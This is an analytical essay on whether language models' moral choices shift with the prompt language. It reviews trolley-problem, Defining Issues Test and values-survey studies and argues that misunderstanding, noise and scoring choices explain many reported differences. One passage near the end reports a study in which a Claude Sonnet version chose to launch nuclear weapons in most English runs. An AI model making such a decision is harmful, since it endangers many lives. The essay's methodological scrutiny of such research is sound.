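The two Llama models in the table match Hindi speakers about as well as they match English speakers, while the other 11 models all score 0.35 or less in Hindi. Qwen 3.5 27B matches Arabic speakers as well as English speakers but scores much lower in Hindi. It can evidently read Hindi, because it scored 0.93 on questions about justice in Hindi translations of the English datasets, though it scored only 0.13 on the translated questions about duties. In Russian, three Qwen models of different sizes all scored 0.52 on the native dataset, which would be unlikely if each model judged the dilemmas separately.

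Problems with the answer format could produce results like these. The models had to give their decision as a numerical code in a strict format, and in one of the paper's examples the Hindi reply contained no readable decision. Some prompts also allowed a "2" for "unsure", which would presumably count as wrong against a two-way human choice. Farid and colleagues report neither the rate of invalid answers nor how evenly people split between the options, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from these failures. Judging from the table, I think they probably account for much of the gap in Hindi and Arabic, while the smaller gaps in Spanish and Chinese are harder to attribute.

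Each language also has only 194 dilemmas, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. Because the scenarios were collected separately for each language, some languages may simply have harder dilemmas or more divided annotators.

### Is the shared reasoning Western?

The models' explanations varied less than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B rate how much each of Qwen 3.5 27B's explanations drew on ten ethical frameworks. Utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences for everyone's well-being, received the most weight in five of the six languages, with 38–56% of the total. In Hindi, deontology, which judges actions by duties and rules, received the most, with 38%. An expert rated 40 of the explanations, half in English and half in Hindi, and gave ratings close to Llama's.

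The prompts probably inflate this agreement. Five of the eight sets of questions come from a benchmark organised around ethical theories, and some prompts name the theory to apply. The Hindi prompt for one set describes the model as an expert in utilitarian ethics, and a model that follows such instructions will sound utilitarian in any language.

Farid and colleagues tested whether the MFQ-2 scores of the people who judged the native dilemmas predicted the models' choices. Concern for care did not predict them in any language, and in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi none of the moral concerns did. This counts against the view that a language brings its speakers' values with it, although 194 dilemmas may be too few to detect modest links. The results don't favour the English-centred view either. If the models had taken on English speakers' values, the links should have been clearest in English,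 but the only significant link there was with fairness, and it was negative.

A different analysis, of 264,897 decisions on translated questions, gives the English-centred view more support. In English, Russian and Chinese, which are quite different languages, wording related to care and fairness made models more likely to permit an action, while wording related to loyalty, authority and sanctity made them less likely to. Arabic, Hindi and Spanish each showed a different pattern. In Hindi, wording related to loyalty made models much more likely to permit an action.

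Farid and colleagues describe the shared reasoning as Western-oriented, partly because earlier research associates outcome-based reasoning with Western societies. That association is loose, since most native English speakers in Costa and colleagues' footbridge experiment rejected the utilitarian choice. People everywhere weigh consequences, so a model that lists the parties affected and compares outcomes need not have learned this from Americans in particular.

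Models may also compare outcomes in the same orderly way in every language because of how they were tuned and prompted, whatever the main language of their training text. Preference tuning rewards explanations that seem balanced and helpful, and the prompts in this study told models to reason step by step. For another model, the training text that matched its replies was mostly in the language of the reply, which makes a purely English source less likely.

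Comparing models before and after preference tuning would help separate these possibilities. If the utilitarian lead appeared only after tuning, and equally in models that learned mainly from Chinese or Japanese text, the tuning method would be the more likely cause. If the lead already existed after pretraining and grew with the share of English text, the English-centred view would have much better support. The explanations in this study all came from one tuned model, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, so they fit either account.

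## The view that the differences are mostly misunderstanding and noise

A model that misreads some of its questions can look as if it has different values. Suppose a model saves the younger of two people 90% of the time when it understands a dilemma, and guesses when it doesn't. In English it understands every prompt, so researchers record 90%. In another language it understands only 60% of them, and the figure becomes

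$$0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.74.$$

The model's preference has not changed, yet a study would report a milder one in that language.

More generally, let $c$ be the share of prompts the model understands, $p$ its preference for an option when it understands, and $g$ how often it picks that option when it doesn't. Then

$$\text{observed share} = c\,p + (1-c)\,g.$$

If a model chooses evenly between the options when it misunderstands a prompt ($g = 0.5$), its measured preference can weaken but never reverse. A reversal is possible if it instead defaults to one answer, as it may, such as the last option in the list, the middle of a rating scale or "can't decide". Suppose a model picks the younger person 90% of the time when it understands the prompt and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If it understands 40% of the prompts, the observed share is $0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.1 = 0.42$,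 and the model seems to favour the older person. The Hindi score of 0.32 that Farid and colleagues reported may be an example of this, since it is about what a model would get by always giving the same answer.

Noise produces differences even when the model understands the prompt perfectly. If the 90% is the model's chance of giving that answer on every dilemma, two English runs of the same dilemma will disagree $2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1 = 18\%$ of the time. In the example, an English run and a run in the other language would disagree 31% of the time. A study with one run per language would count all of that 31% as an effect of language.

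### The Defining Issues Test in six languages

Two early studies of moral reasoning across languages show how hard it is to tell poor comprehension from different values. *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) used the Defining Issues Test, which the psychologist James Rest developed from Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development. In that theory, people's reasons for moral judgments progress from self-interest and personal ties, to upholding rules and social norms, and then to abstract principles such as justice and individual rights, which make up the post-conventional level.

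In one of the dilemmas, a software engineer named Timmy has promised to officiate at his best friend's wedding, but finds a bug that puts customers' privacy at risk and that only he can fix. The model says what Timmy should do, then reads 12 considerations, such as whether he might be fired, and ranks the four that matter most. Each consideration belongs to a stage of Kohlberg's theory, which the model isn't told. The post-conventional score, or P-score, is

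$$P = 10 \times \sum_{i=1}^{4} (5-i)\, s_i,$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if the consideration ranked $i$-th is post-conventional and 0 otherwise. A model whose first and third choices are post-conventional gets $40 + 20 = 60$.

Khandelwal and colleagues used five dilemmas from the original test and four newer ones, translated them with Google Translate, and had native speakers check the translations. In each language, they ran each dilemma with 48 orderings of the options and considerations.

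| Model | English | Spanish | Russian | Chinese | Swahili | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.7 | 54.1 | 53.3 | 49.4 | 47.4 | 42.4 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 48.1 | 51.2 | 42.3 | 45.3 | 39.1 | 25.6 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 48.9 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 36.2 | 30.3 | not tested |

ChatGPT's P-score in Hindi was no better than random, so we can't conclude from it that ChatGPT is more selfish in Hindi. A model that picks its four considerations at random has an expected P-score equal to the percentage of considerations that are post-conventional, which is about 33 if 4 of the 12 are. A low P-score can mean that a respondent cares more about rules or self-interest, but it can also mean that the respondent couldn't read the 12 considerations, compare them and return a ranking.

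The individual results suggest that ChatGPT had trouble with the task. It gave no usable Hindi answers to one dilemma, and on five others its average was exactly 10, 20, 30 or 40. Because every reply scores a multiple of ten, such round averages suggest that very few of the 48 replies per dilemma were readable. Llama 2 answered Swahili and even Chinese prompts in English. Khandelwal and colleagues themselves suspected that the answers in Hindi and Swahili were either random or translations of English answers.

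GPT-4's results fit this explanation less well. On the Heinz dilemma, in which a man considers stealing a drug to save his dying wife, its score fell from 64.0 in English to 27.0 in Hindi, but also to 34.3 in Chinese and 37.9 in Russian. On a dilemma about giving a friend undeserved first authorship of a paper, it scored slightly higher in Hindi and Swahili than in English. If GPT-4 simply read Hindi badly, its Hindi scores on both dilemmas should have fallen towards the random baseline. Its overall P-score in Russian was within three points of its score in English, yet its Russian verdicts were among the most different from its English ones.

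All three models date from 2023 and are much weaker than current ones. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports a rerun on a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, but only in English and Chinese. R1's P-scores were 35 in English and 29 in Chinese, both about 20 points below GPT-4's. R1 comes from a Chinese company and was trained to reason at length in both languages, so poor comprehension is an unlikely reason for its low scores. The gap between its English and Chinese scores is about six points, the same as GPT-4's.

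High scores are also hard to interpret. For *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) had 13 newer models answer six dilemmas in writing and used another model to assign each answer to one of Kohlberg's stages. They classed 86% of the answers as post-conventional, compared with about 20% for people. Even the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged above stage 5. Some models justified their choices with high principles, though the choices themselves fit a lower stage better. Kasat and colleagues conclude that training has taught models to sound principled. If they are right, a lower score in Hindi could mean that this style carries over poorly into Hindi, rather than that the model misread the dilemma or holds other values.

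### Dilemmas that come with the values supplied

Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language*, tried to keep the model's own values from affecting its answers. They paired each of four dilemmas with 18 ethical policies and told the model to decide strictly by the policy. In the authorship dilemma, for example, one policy puts loyalty above impartiality and another does the reverse. Each policy has a correct answer, so a model can do well regardless of what it would have chosen on its own.

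GPT-4 chose correctly 93.3% of the time in English, 88.4% in Spanish, 87.2% in Russian, 79.4% in Arabic, 71.5% in Swahili, 69.9% in Chinese and 62.7% in Hindi. ChatGPT scored 58.8% in English and 51.8% in Hindi. The policies come in opposing pairs, so a model that ignored them and always gave its usual verdict would score about 50%. ChatGPT was close to that in every language, so its results provide little evidence about the effect of language.

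If GPT-4 scores 93.3% on prompts it understands and 50% on the rest, the formula gives

$$0.627 = 0.933\,c + 0.5\,(1-c),$$

so $c$ is about 0.29. On these assumptions, GPT-4 followed fewer than a third of the Hindi prompts as well as it followed the English ones. When asked for its own moral views in Hindi, it could have looked quite different from its English self without having different values.

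The same calculation gives 0.46 for Chinese, which is hard to believe, since GPT-4 had been trained on far more Chinese than Swahili. A fixed preference for one verdict would also lower the score, so Agarwal and colleagues split the errors into two kinds. *Bias* is how often the model gives its usual verdict when the policy requires the opposite, and *confusion* is how often it departs from its usual verdict when the policy supports it. Bias could come from values or from failing to take in the policy, but confusion is hard to explain by values, because the model's usual verdict already agrees with the policy. GPT-4 had the least of both, and Llama 2 had the most confusion. English and Spanish had similar patterns of bias in all three models, as did Hindi and Chinese. Agarwal and colleagues took this as a hint that poor performance wasn't the full explanation, but they could not tell whether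 the biases reflected culture.

A later result suggests that the setup contributed to the low Chinese score. In *Moral Reasoning Across Languages*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) also gave GPT-4 dilemmas with explicit moral principles to guide its decisions. Its accuracy was 91.1% in English, 90.6% in Chinese and 91.3% in Russian, but 85.6% in Vietnamese and 82.0% in Indonesian. The dilemmas were different from the earlier ones, and bilingual annotators had checked and corrected the translations. GPT-4 could evidently apply a moral principle in Chinese, so awkward translations of abstract policies may have caused many of the earlier errors.

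### Noise within one language

Answers also depend on how researchers ask and how they count. Libovický put 143 survey questions to four small models, varying whether the model gave only a number or wrote out its reasoning first, and whether it always chose the most probable next word or picked words partly at random (sampling). Many studies treat these two choices as technical details.

The table shows the average squared difference between each model's answers and those of Americans. The middle column gives the range in English across all four combinations of these choices. The last column gives the range across English, German and Czech with the method fixed (written reasoning, most probable word).

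| Model | Four methods, one language | Three languages, one method |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.059–0.098 | 0.071–0.088 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.022–0.188 | 0.163–0.196 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.062–0.199 | 0.116–0.199 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 0.059–0.165 | 0.130–0.369 |

For three of the four models, changing the method made more difference than changing the language. These effects are large, since Americans' and Germans' answers differ by only 0.016 on the same measure. The exception is EuroLLM, whose German and Czech answers were much further from Americans' answers than its English ones were. These answers were also further from Germans' and Czechs' answers, so the shift was not towards the speakers' values.

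The choice of score can even reverse a conclusion, such as whether sampling makes a model's answers more American. Libovický also used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares whole distributions instead of averages (lower means closer). When Llama 3 gave bare numbers in English, switching to sampling reduced the distance between its average answers and Americans' from 0.098 to 0.073, but raised the divergence from 1.71 to 2.99.

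A model can also match people's answers to individual questions but combine those answers in unrealistic ways. In surveys, some opinions tend to go together. For example, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický compared these correlations in models and people. In Mistral's best setup, which scored 0.022, the answers were too strongly correlated, and the pattern of correlations was much further from Americans' than that of any country in the comparison, including Iran and China.

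Libovický found that the averages took about 100 samples to settle, while most earlier studies used between 1 and 10. In the example at the start, the gap between languages is 16 percentage points. With 10 runs of a single dilemma, the standard error on the 74% figure is 14 points, so chance could easily produce much of the gap. With 100 runs, the standard error is about 4 points. Averaging over many dilemmas also reduces this error, but it does not reduce the effect of using a different method in each language.

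### Controls that separate misunderstanding from values

The most direct control is to ask the model what happened in the story. After a dilemma in Swahili, a researcher can ask in Swahili who made the promise and what will happen if they break it. If the model understands 60% of the prompts and guesses evenly on the rest, rearranging the formula recovers its preference:

$$p = \frac{0.74 - 0.4 \times 0.5}{0.6} = 0.9.$$

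The correction depends on accurate estimates of $c$ and $g$. Recalling who made a promise is easier than weighing it against another duty, so questions about such details probably overstate how well the model understood the dilemma. Dropping every story the model fails to understand removes the need to estimate $g$, but the remaining stories are easier and may not be the same ones in each language.

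Another control is to include moral questions with obvious answers. Zhou and colleagues removed ambiguous cases from an existing set of short moral questions and translated the rest. GPT-4 answered 96.5% correctly in English and 86.7% in Vietnamese. Llama 3 8B scored 88.3% in English, 65.2% in Vietnamese and 63.0% in Indonesian, where random guessing would score about 50%. If Llama 3 also judged harder dilemmas differently in Indonesian, researchers should first suspect poor comprehension rather than a cultural difference. But the correct answers come from an English-language dataset, so a few of the errors could be real disagreements.

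Some of the 12 considerations in the Defining Issues Test are irrelevant to the dilemma, and a respondent who ranks them highly probably isn't reading carefully. Khandelwal and colleagues ignored these choices in their analysis, but counting them by language would have shown whether the low Hindi scores came from careless picks or from a preference for rules and self-interest.

Repeated sampling measures how much a model's verdicts vary by chance, and rewording measures how much they vary with phrasing. If five English paraphrases of a dilemma produce verdicts as varied as its English, Hindi and Russian versions do, there is no reason to attribute the variation to language. Researchers need to run all of these controls in every language with the same settings, including whether the model reasons before answering. For example, *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* found that on one set of questions about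 cultural values, DeepSeek-R1 usually wrote 500 to 700 tokens of reasoning in English but often none in Chinese. The missing reasoning may partly explain differences between its English and Chinese answers on that set.

### What misunderstanding and noise can't explain

Random error averages out over enough runs. Misunderstanding doesn't, because it pulls answers towards whatever the model does when confused, but its effect should shrink as models get better at a language. Some of the differences between languages neither average out nor shrink as models improve.

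Khandelwal and colleagues found a gap between English and Hindi of 22 points for ChatGPT but 13 for GPT-4, as one would expect if poor comprehension were the cause. But the gap between English and Chinese grew from 3 points to 6. Waight and colleagues' results on China's government are a clearer case against this explanation, since the gap between languages there also grew with the more capable model.

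Agarwal and colleagues also ran their dilemmas without any policy. In one, Rajesh can rent a house in a vegetarian neighbourhood only if he hides that he eats meat. In most of the six other languages, GPT-4 gave the opposite verdict to its English one. Its answers were split in Hindi, Russian and Swahili, where the more common verdict made up only 57–67% of them, so reversals in those languages could be noise. In Arabic, Chinese and Spanish it gave the same verdict every time, whatever the order of the options. Since only three of the six languages had split answers, at least one of the reversals must have been unanimous. Guessing would almost never produce a unanimous reversal, but a consistent misreading could.

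The content of an answer can also rule out misreading. Asked in Chinese whether a fictional country called Auroria should share its clean energy technology with a hostile neighbour, DeepSeek-R1 said yes and appealed to China's policy of building "a community with a shared future for mankind". The question doesn't mention China, but the answer gets the two countries, their quarrel and the choice right. More generally, R1 tended to put professional duty above personal trust and social norms above individual needs when answering in Chinese, and did the reverse in English. These observations come from a fairly small number of answers that the researchers read by hand, but they describe a shift towards particular values rather than random variation.

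A shift that appears in many models is also unlikely to be random, although a mistranslated sentence would mislead every model in the same way. Farid and colleagues found differences between languages on natively collected dilemmas too, so translation can't explain all of them.

*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* comes closest to testing whether such a shift goes beyond noise. It compared nine languages on stories where the right answer depends on whether institutions work, such as paying a bribe or evading taxes, and on control stories about private dilemmas, such as deceiving a friend. If noise were the only cause, ratings should vary between languages about equally on both. When the stories left it unclear whether the institutions were failing, ratings varied more between languages than on the control stories (p = .007). When the stories stated the failure outright,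 the difference from the controls was not significant. The main planned test, which directly compared the unclear and explicit stories, also missed significance (p = .086), and an earlier study with 48,128 ratings had found no effect.

Greater variation on unclear stories is weak evidence against noise, because a small difference in wording will change a model's answer when it is nearly undecided but not when the wrong is obvious. The direction of the differences is more informative. Models judged extortion by officials more strictly in Danish and Japanese than in Hindi and Bengali, which fits how common corruption is where people speak these languages. Across all nine languages, however, differences in judgment were only weakly correlated with differences in institutions (0.16). The correlation rose to 0.52 only when Chinese was excluded, which was not part of the original plan. Models were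 also most permissive in Hindi, although Bangladesh, where people speak Bengali, has a worse corruption score than India.

Poor comprehension could also make models seem more lenient about bribery in Hindi and Bengali than in Japanese. Models have read less text in Hindi and Bengali, and a model that is unsure of a story may choose a rating nearer the middle of the scale, which would look like tolerance if its usual rating is strict. This could be tested in a language with little training text whose speakers live under strong institutions, for example Icelandic. Comprehension would be a poor explanation if models judged bribery as strictly in Icelandic as in Danish, but if they were as lenient as in Bengali, that would be evidence against the institutional explanation.

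## Trolley problems in 107 languages compared with human choices

Jin and colleagues put trolley problems to 19 models in 107 languages and compared the models' choices with about 40 million human ones. The experiment shows less than its size suggests about whether a model takes on the values of a language's speakers, mainly because of how the score works and which human answers it uses.

### The human choices

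The human data come from the Moral Machine, a website described in *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018). It opened in English in June 2016 and later added nine other languages. Visitors saw 13 crashes in a row, each drawn as a pair of pictures, and clicked on the outcome they preferred. In one example, a car with failed brakes can stay on course and kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, or swerve and kill its three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. More than 2.3 million people took part, and Awad and colleagues inferred each person's country from their internet address.

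The researchers calculated how much each attribute changed a character's chance of survival. People spared the young 49 percentage points more often than the elderly, which means they chose the young about 74.5% of the time when the choice was between a young group and an elderly one. They also strongly preferred humans to pets and more lives to fewer. Their preferences for women, fit people and people of higher status were weaker.

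The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three clusters that roughly follow geography and culture. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the Southern cluster, which includes Latin America. The same clusters appeared among people who saw the pictures but never opened the written descriptions, so the language on the screen probably did not cause the differences between countries.

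The participants chose to visit the site, so they don't represent their countries. The question format may also have created some of their preferences. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray changed the format in several studies and found that people overwhelmingly wanted cars to ignore gender, age and status. If they are right, a model that spares men and women equally often could be closer to what people want than to the choices they made on the site.

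### Six preferences and one score

Jin and colleagues wrote 460 English dilemmas in the style of the Moral Machine, worded so that the model had to choose. Google Translate put them into the other languages. With two option orders, this gave $460 \times 2 \times 107 = 98{,}440$ prompts. (The 107 languages include Hebrew twice, under two different codes.)

They then described each model by how often it spares humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the elderly, people of higher status over lower, the fit over the less fit, and women over men. The misalignment score is the distance defined earlier, with a maximum of about 2.45. The table compares the reported averages of one model, Llama 3.1 70B, with an invented population whose preferences are roughly as strong as those in the Moral Machine. It also includes two imaginary models, one that flips a coin and one that always makes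 the more popular choice.

| Share sparing... | Invented population | Llama 3.1 70B | Coin flipper | Always the popular choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.80 | 0.871 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| More lives | 0.75 | 0.804 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| The young | 0.75 | 0.763 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Higher status | 0.65 | 0.657 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| The fit | 0.60 | 0.702 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Women | 0.55 | 0.846 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
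| **Distance** | | **0.33** | **0.50** | **0.81** |

For Llama, the calculation is

$$\sqrt{0.071^2 + 0.054^2 + 0.013^2 + 0.007^2 + 0.102^2 + 0.296^2} \approx 0.33.$$

More than four fifths of the sum under the square root comes from the preference for women. Jin and colleagues likewise found that Llama 3.1 70B differed most from people on gender.

The published score for this model is higher, at 0.55. One likely reason is that the score averages a separate distance for each language, weighted by the number of speakers. If a model spares the young too often in one language and too rarely in another, the errors cancel when its preferences are averaged across languages, but not when the distances are.

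### A coin would have done well

Only three of the 19 models scored below 0.6, a score that corresponds to a typical difference of about 24 percentage points on each preference. The table shows these three and five others. The third column is the standard deviation of a model's preferences across languages, apparently in percentage points. The last column shows how often the model kept its choice when the two options swapped places.

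| Model | Misalignment | Variation between languages | Same choice after swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 | 18.0 | 95.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.56 | 15.3 | 95.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.57 | 14.9 | 94.1% |
| GPT-3 | 0.64 | 15.1 | 87.1% |
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 15.8 | 98.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.08 | 24.7 | 99.0% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 1.20 | 21.1 | 98.6% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1.45 | 18.1 | 99.5% |

In the invented example, the coin flipper scores 0.50, which is better than the published score of every real model. Its score depends on the human preferences, but a coin flipper does well whenever these are moderate. A good score can therefore mean either that a model weighs lives roughly as people do or that it has no clear preferences.

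The last column supports this. The four models least affected by option order kept their choice at least 98.6% of the time when the order was swapped, and all scored above 1.05, while the three with the best scores changed their choice 4–6% of the time. Position bias makes a model look moderate, because each dilemma appears in both orders and a model that always picks the first option ends up at exactly 50% on every preference. The bias is too rare here to explain much of the scores directly, but it suggests that the models with good scores were less decided.

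GPT-4o Mini spared humans over pets every time, and Jin and colleagues attribute its poor score of 1.45 to such all-or-nothing choices. These choices can't fully explain the score. Worldwide, people lean towards the first-named group on all six preferences. A model that leans the same way can differ from them by at most 0.5 on each, so its score can't exceed $\sqrt{6 \times 0.5^2} \approx 1.22$. To reach 1.45, GPT-4o Mini must have leaned the opposite way from people on some preferences in many languages, unless the paper's human figures are on a different scale from the model's.

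The experiment's settings also make the models' preferences look more absolute than they are. Jin and colleagues had each model always choose the most probable next word. A model that gives sparing the young a 51% probability in every dilemma therefore spares them 100% of the time, as does a model that gives it 99%. The human share of 74.5% partly reflects disagreement between people, which has no equivalent in a single model answering this way. Other Moral Machine replications have found the same pattern. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, larger models come close to people's overall preferences but express them in an exaggerated, almost deterministic form.

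### Differences between languages

The standard deviation across languages ranged from 14.7 to 24.7 for the 19 models, so the prompt language clearly affected the choices. For each of three models, Jin and colleagues sorted the languages into four clusters by how similar the choices were. The clusters don't resemble the Moral Machine's cultural regions, as we would expect them to if prompting a model in a language elicited the values of its speakers. For Llama 3.1 70B, one cluster contains English, Chinese, Arabic and Finnish, and another contains German, Bengali and Swahili. Dutch is grouped with Yoruba, Tamil and Hawaiian, while the closely related Afrikaans is with English and Chinese.

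Llama always spared humans over pets except in the language cluster that includes Dutch. Most of the other languages in that cluster, including Hmong, Igbo, Maori and Somali, have little text available for training. A model that misreads some dilemmas will spare more pets by accident, so poor comprehension is a simpler explanation than a shared preference for animals.

The clusters also change from model to model. English and Chinese are together for Llama 3.1 70B but apart for GPT-4, and for GPT-4, Spanish shares a cluster with only Cebuano, Latin and Tajik. The two copies of Hebrew ended up in the same cluster for Llama and GPT-4 but in different clusters for GPT-3, so at least for GPT-3, a difference in cluster need not reflect any difference in language. The clustering method, k-means, also produces as many groups as the researcher asks for, even when the languages vary smoothly with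 no natural boundaries.

Llama 3.1 70B's misalignment was 0.38 in Chinese, 0.51 in Hindi, 0.54 in Arabic, 0.58 in English and 0.68 in Spanish. It was 0.37 in Luxembourgish, which is surprising if the score measures how well a model has learned human values, since very little of its training text can have been in Luxembourgish. The score may be low partly because Llama spared the fit over the less fit only about half the time in the cluster of languages that includes Luxembourgish, and people's own preference for the fit is weak.

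Jin and colleagues also tested whether models do worse in languages with fewer speakers. Across the 19 models, the correlations between misalignment and number of speakers ranged from −0.07 to 0.09, and none was significant. They conclude that there is no strong evidence of "language inequality".

That conclusion overrates the models. The number of speakers is a poor measure of how much text a model was trained on, since Dutch has far fewer speakers than Bengali but probably more text online. Speaker numbers are also very uneven, so a few very large languages largely determine the correlation. More importantly, misunderstanding often pushes answers towards 50%, and answers near 50% score well, so a model could understand half the world's languages badly and still show no link between misalignment and number of speakers.

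### Which people the models are compared with

The human data are organised by country and the model data by language. The paper's main text describes matching them using the number of people who speak each language in each country, but according to an appendix, the main analysis does not use this matching. The charts compare every group of languages with one overall human preference, so the score of 0.38 in Chinese seems to measure distance from the worldwide average, not from the preferences of people in China.

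This matters for the view that a language brings its speakers' values with it. People in Eastern countries favour the young less than the world as a whole does, so a model that perfectly matched Chinese participants when prompted in Chinese would differ from the world average and get a worse score. A model could also get a low score in Chinese, meaning that it is close to the world average, without having learned anything about Chinese preferences.

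Matching by country would help only partly. The Moral Machine ran in ten languages, so people in Georgia or Hungary either used one of those or relied on the pictures. This means that nobody made choices in most of the 107 languages. The paper's list of countries also pairs Rwanda with English and Senegal with French, though most people in those countries have a different first language.

### The same dilemmas in ten languages

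*Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (Vida, Damken and Lauscher, 2024) is a smaller experiment that avoids some of these problems. The researchers generated 6,500 scenarios with the Moral Machine's own code and used its translations in all ten languages. They kept all nine of its attributes, adding whether the car changes course, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. Native speakers translated the instructions. Seven of the 12 models gave enough usable answers to analyse.

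Every model with clear preferences showed different ones in different languages, but none reproduced the Moral Machine's clusters. Vida and colleagues had expected models to reflect the cultures of a language's speakers, but concluded that they do not. The test is coarse because it assigns whole languages to the three regions, and Spanish alone represents the Southern one. The share of unusable sessions also varied by language, and across all 12 models it was 38% in Arabic and 1% in English.

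This experiment confirms, with real human data, that random answers score well. Three of the seven models (two versions of MPT and the smallest Falcon) chose more or less at random. Their error was 0.32–0.34 on the difference scale, where people's preference for the young is 0.49. That was better than GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B, and only slightly worse than the best model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, at 0.30. An error of 0.32 on that scale is 0.16 as a share, which over six preferences comes to $0.16 \times \sqrt{6} \approx 0.39$ on Jin and colleagues' score. The real figure for random answers is probably somewhat higher, because people have little preference on two of the three attributes that Jin and colleagues left out. It would still compare well with the 0.55 of their best model.

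Llama 3 70B was tested in both experiments, with opposite results. In Jin and colleagues' data, it chose to save humans over pets 93.8% of the time and more lives over fewer 83.2% of the time. In Vida and colleagues' data, it preferred to save pets, smaller groups, people of lower status and passengers. People prefer the opposite in all four cases.

The wording of the task is a likely explanation for the reversal. Jin and colleagues have the model complete a sentence about whom the car should save, while Vida and colleagues have it choose between scenario 1 and scenario 2, each describing who gets run over. If the model treats the second task as a question about whom to save, it will pick the group it favors, and its answer will count as a decision to kill them. That would reverse several preferences at once. Nobody has tested this explanation, but something about the method reversed Llama's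 apparent values, which is a bigger change than most of those between languages in either experiment.

### Newer dilemma experiments

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) asked slightly newer models, including DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, whom a robot should help first. In one scenario, a hotel robot must evacuate either three wheelchair users or one. They paired the United States with English, China with Chinese, Japan with Japanese, and Mexico with Spanish, and collected 57,600 decisions in total.

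They checked whether a model favoured the larger group, the young or people of higher status more strongly for countries where Moral Machine participants did. For example, the preference for saving more lives is much stronger in the United States than in Japan, where it was the weakest of 117 countries. The measure, Kendall's τ, is the number of country pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by all pairs. It is 1 if every pair is in the right order and about 0 for a model that ignores the countries. Unlike a measure of distance from human choices, τ gives no advantage to an indecisive model, since choosing by coin flip would also average 0.

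The overall result was 0.086, and Mistral Large did best with 0.315. On choices between many and few, models gave the same share in every country in nearly half the conditions. In about half of all cases, all 100 runs of a prompt gave the same answer, even though the models picked words partly at random. So the all-or-nothing choices in the earlier experiments did not come only from always taking the most probable word.

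Position bias could still explain some of this uniformity, because the larger, younger or higher-status party was always option A. Ng and Kasneci checked for this by subtracting the same small amount from every share, but that can hardly change the order of the countries. Language and country also vary together, and three of the four prompt types name the country, so the low score doesn't isolate the effect of language. It does show that language and country together rarely produced local preferences.

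In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, Dao-Sy, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on Jin and colleagues' dilemmas. For each of 20 countries, they compared the models' answers in the country's language with the choices of people there. They then gave the models descriptions of typical people from the country (young, middle-aged, older and overall), based on World Values Survey data, and combined the resulting preferences. This reduced the distance between the models' and humans' choices by 10–24% for six models and 3% for the smallest. Asking in the local language had evidently left a gap that information about the people could partly close. The experiment had no English condition, so it can't show whether using the local language had already closed some of the gap.

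In newer models, the size of the language effect depends heavily on the dilemma. In *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?*, the standard deviation across nine languages was between 0.04 and 0.34 points on a five-point scale for stories about institutions. These are averages over six models, so opposite shifts in different models may have cancelled out. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports a much larger effect in a version of Claude Sonnet that had to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. It chose to launch in 93% of runs when both the prompt and the reasoning were in English, and in 7% when both were in Japanese. But when the English prompt did not explicitly instruct the model to reason in English, the figure was 40%.

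Wording can change a model's answers this much even within one language. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) put the footbridge dilemma to several models in differently worded English prompts. The share of answers in favour of pushing the person rose from 2% to 71% for o3-mini and from 5% to 43% for o3, while GPT-4o never chose to push.

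## Whether asking in a country's language brings answers closer to its surveys

National surveys allow a more direct test than trolley problems do. Interviewers for the World Values Survey and the related European Values Study ask people in about 90 countries the same questions, in the languages they speak. A researcher can give a model the Egyptian questionnaire in Arabic and measure how far its answers are from Egyptians' answers.

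To show that the language brings out its people's values, the answers have to meet two conditions. If $D(\ell, c)$ is the distance between a model's answers in language $\ell$ and the survey answers of country $c$, the conditions are

$$D(\text{local}, c) < D(\text{English}, c) \quad \text{and} \quad D(\text{local}, c) < D(\text{local}, c')$$

for other countries $c'$. Under the first condition, a model's Danish answers must be closer to Danes than its English answers are. Under the second, its Danish answers must be closer to Danes than to Americans or Brazilians.

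Answers that only become more moderate in Danish can meet the first condition but not the second. Conversely, a model whose default values resemble those of Protestant Europe, as Tao and colleagues found for OpenAI's models, may match Danes better than Americans even when asked in English, in which case the match can't be attributed to the Danish prompt.

The second condition is also rather strict when neighbouring countries hold similar views. Answers in Arabic could move most of the way from Americans' views to Egyptians' views and still fail because they end up slightly nearer to Jordanians' views. A looser version requires only that switching languages moves the answers towards the country more than towards others.

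### The survey's own questions in the survey's languages

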